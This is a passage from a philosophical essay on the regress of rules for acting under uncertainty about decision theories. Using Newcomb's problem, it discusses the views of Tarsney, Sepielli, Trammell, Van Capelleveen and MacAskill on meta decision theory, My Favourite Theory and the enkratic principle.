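My Favourite Theory also fails to compromise, as Tarsney notes. Suppose the earlier chooser, with a credence of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT, has a credence of 0.6 in My Favourite Theory and 0.4 in the neutral rule at every level from 2 upwards. If My Favourite Theory adopts the values of whichever theory she finds most credible, it favors two-boxing by $1,000 at level 2, while MDT favors one-boxing by $97,000. At level 3, My Favourite Theory adopts its own level 2 values, so it still favors two-boxing by $1,000. The neutral rule favors one-boxing by 0.4 × $97,000 − 0.6 × $1,000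 = $38,200 at level 3, but this margin falls to about $4 by level 7, and at level 8 the rule favors two-boxing by $599.

If the two credences are reversed, the values settle at a $69,000 advantage for one-boxing. So moderate doubts about MDT hardly affect the case for hedging, but anyone who thinks at every level that My Favourite Theory is more likely than not to be correct ends up following it, however high the stakes are for EDT.

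Tarsney gives further reasons to think convergence isn't a general solution. Many theories are incomplete or give only rankings, so they don't fit on the scale. An ideally rational agent might also have some credence in infinitely many rules whose values have no upper or lower limit, which could prevent convergence even if each rule compromised.

### Sepielli on leaps and orders of rationality

Most people don't feel trapped in a regress when they make decisions. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli explains this by distinguishing uncertainty that people are conscious of from uncertainty that they aren't. He wouldn't bet his life on what notes a guitar's strings are, so he has some doubt, but he can play a chord without thinking. With a banjo, he is consciously unsure and has to work the chord out. People need a rule only for their conscious uncertainty, and at some level they no longer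 have any.

He admits that this explains how people manage to act but doesn't show that they act well. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a child should take a medicine. She drinks some coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription. This wouldn't reassure the child's parents any more than if she had written it despite her doubts.

Sepielli thinks meta rules postpone recklessness rather than eliminate it. Someone who acts on one rule alone gives no weight to others that might be correct. If she goes up a level, she can take account of all the rules she now finds plausible. She will still eventually act on some rule without weighing alternatives to it, but her decision will be better informed. This is a reason to consider MDT, but not a reason to stop at that level.

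In *What to do when you don't know what to do when you...*, Sepielli (2014) discusses the conflict between levels of the regress. He imagines that Solomon must decide whether to jail a murderer, Norman, for the sake of retribution. Solomon thinks retribution is probably justified. A book on moral uncertainty implies that he should free Norman because it might not be, but Solomon jails him anyway. Sepielli distinguishes perspectival from systemic rationality. In the perspectival sense, neither choice is rational for Solomon. Systemic rationality may come in several orders, which can recommend different things, and there may be no common standard for weighing them against each other.

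In Newcomb's problem, this would mean that if CDT is the correct theory at level 1 and MDT at level 2, the chooser ought to take both boxes in one sense and one box in another. Neither "ought" would be final. This view avoids arbitrarily treating one level as special, and it removes the apparent contradiction in Tim's advice. But the chooser can't both take and leave the thousand dollars, and the view may not determine which "ought" she should act on.

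According to Trammell, Sepielli hopes that each higher level will permanently rule out at least one option, until it is clear what the agent should do. The gamble worth exactly 1/3 is a counterexample, since no finite level rules out either option.

### One norm that binds everyone

Tarsney argues that the regress can stop only if at least one norm applies to people whether or not they accept it. He considers an agent who can reason as much as she likes at no cost but has no special insight into which norms are correct. This prevents her from excusing herself on the ground that further thought would take too long. His argument has four premises:

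- An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true norm that applies to her permits it.
- If norms apply only to people who accept them, an agent who doubts a norm that permits an option, because she takes seriously another that forbids it, needs a higher norm permitting her to act despite the doubt.
- At every level, she should have some credence in a norm that forbids the option.
- Rational choice is at least sometimes possible for her.

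The first three imply that she can never choose rationally, which contradicts the fourth. Tarsney rejects the assumption that norms apply only to people who accept them.

He also has a simpler argument for this conclusion. Suppose a requirement of rationality applied only to people who were at least 50% confident of it. Someone who was 47% confident that she was required to do something could then infer with certainty that she wasn't. This is absurd, because people can be wrong about what rationality requires, as they can about other things.

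Tarsney proposes that only one norm has this status, the enkratic principle, which in its familiar form requires people to do what they believe they ought to do. To cover uncertainty, he generalises it to a rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the objective reasons to choose it. He uses this version as an example but leans towards a slightly different one. Under the principle, what a person rationally ought to do depends on her credences about her reasons, including those in moral theories, but not on her credences about what rationality requires. The principle therefore still applies to her if she doubts it, and she never needs a level-3 rule.

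He stops there because he thinks rationality consists in responding properly to one's beliefs about reasons. A person who believes she has a strong reason to do something, but is not at all moved by it, is responding badly to her own view of the situation. But a belief that an act is irrational isn't itself a belief about the reasons for or against it, so it doesn't have to move her in the same way.

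This proposal supports MDT less than it might seem to. CDT and EDT are theories of what people rationally ought to do, and on Tarsney's view, beliefs about what one rationally ought to do make no difference. Someone who wants the money for herself and knows that a million dollars is better than a thousand may have no doubts about her objective reasons. Her credence in EDT would then be irrelevant. Also, the enkratic principle uses expected values, which have to be calculated with either causal or evidential probabilities, and her credences don't determine which.

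A defender of MDT could treat causal and evidential utilitarianism as different moral theories, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest for choices like Moral Newcomb. The enkratic principle would then allow hedging in moral choices but not in selfish ones. She could instead claim that MDT itself is the norm that binds everyone, but she would need a new argument, because Tarsney's reason for stopping at his principle is also a reason to ignore doubts about CDT and EDT.

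Tarsney mentions, but does not endorse, another way to avoid the problem, which is to let people ignore small enough doubts about a norm. This fits badly with MDT, because someone who takes one box because of a 0.2% credence in EDT can hardly dismiss a 0.2% credence in a rival to MDT for being small.

### The regress with imprecise credences

Van Capelleveen thinks that neither a single meta rule nor an infinite hierarchy can work for people who are unsure how to act on imprecise credences. The objection to a single meta rule is that it would be a variation on one of the disputed rules. This objection also applies to the enkratic principle, because using that principle with imprecise credences requires a way to compare expected choiceworthiness across a range of credences, and the available proposal closely resembles two of the disputed rules.

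The argument against a hierarchy uses a case in which the rules disagree at every level. We can build one from Newcomb's problem. The earlier chooser's credence in EDT ranges from 0.05% to 5%, and she is certain that the opaque box is empty. The rule that compares each option's lowest MEV permits only two-boxing. An optimistic rule compares the highest MEVs, which are $49,500 for one-boxing and $1,500 for two-boxing, so it permits only one-boxing. She finds both rules credible. Suppose that she also has credence in two rules at each higher level, and that they always disagree in the same way.

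If what she ought to do depends on the whole hierarchy, nothing in it makes either option permissible. But every rule she takes seriously implies that at least one option is permissible, so she can be certain that one is. The hierarchy therefore conflicts with what all its rules imply. Van Capelleveen thinks this undermines MacAskill's view that people in odd epistemic situations may have no fact to guide them, because her situation supports certainty that some option is permissible.

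Van Capelleveen counts an option as permissible only if the hierarchy settles that it is, but a defender of hierarchies can reject this step. MacAskill could say that one of the options is permissible but that there is no fact about which. In the same way, someone can be certain that a man is either bald or not bald even if he is a borderline case and there is no fact about which. Van Capelleveen considers a similar reply, that rationality sometimes gives no verdict, and calls it a last resort that needs independent support.

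The case also depends on rules that only sort options into permitted and forbidden, so there are no values that could move closer together at higher levels. If the rules gave values that met Trammell's conditions, this kind of permanent deadlock could arise only between options that were exactly tied.

Van Capelleveen recommends following the correct rule for imprecise credences, whichever it is, and suggests that people might use a meta rule as a practical method for finding the options that the correct rule permits. But they can't check whether the method works without knowing the correct rule, so van Capelleveen is pessimistic about guidance. This conclusion covers only imprecise credences, though it casts some doubt on meta rules in general.

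### How much must a person take for granted?

Every proposal that offers guidance relies on something a person could doubt. MacAskill assumes that a person ought to do something if every theory she takes seriously recommends it. Trammell relies on the Dominance Principle and concedes that people may rarely or never be certain of it. So Tarsney seems right that some norm must apply even to those who reject it.

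Each proposal requires a person to give up something different. Tarsney's principle gives definite answers in most moral choices, but as it stands it ignores the uncertainty that MDT is meant to handle. On Sepielli's view, she can keep every level but may have to do without a final answer. On Van Capelleveen's solution, there is a correct rule, but she may have no way to identify it. MacAskill's approach seems to require the smallest sacrifice from someone who wants to hedge between CDT and EDT. She has to accept that there is sometimes no fact about what is most rational, but Trammell's result suggests that such cases are rare if the rules she takes seriously use a common scale and compromise.

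This approach still doesn't justify stopping at level 2. The main argument for MDT is that uncertainty about decision theories should count the same way as uncertainty about the world, and that argument applies equally to uncertainty about MDT. A follower of MDT who seriously doubts it should therefore let her doubts affect her choice. If they favor a somewhat more cautious rule, she will still take one box in the standard Newcomb's problem at almost any credence in EDT that would have led her to do so without those doubts, but she will take both boxes if they favor My Favourite Theory strongly enough.
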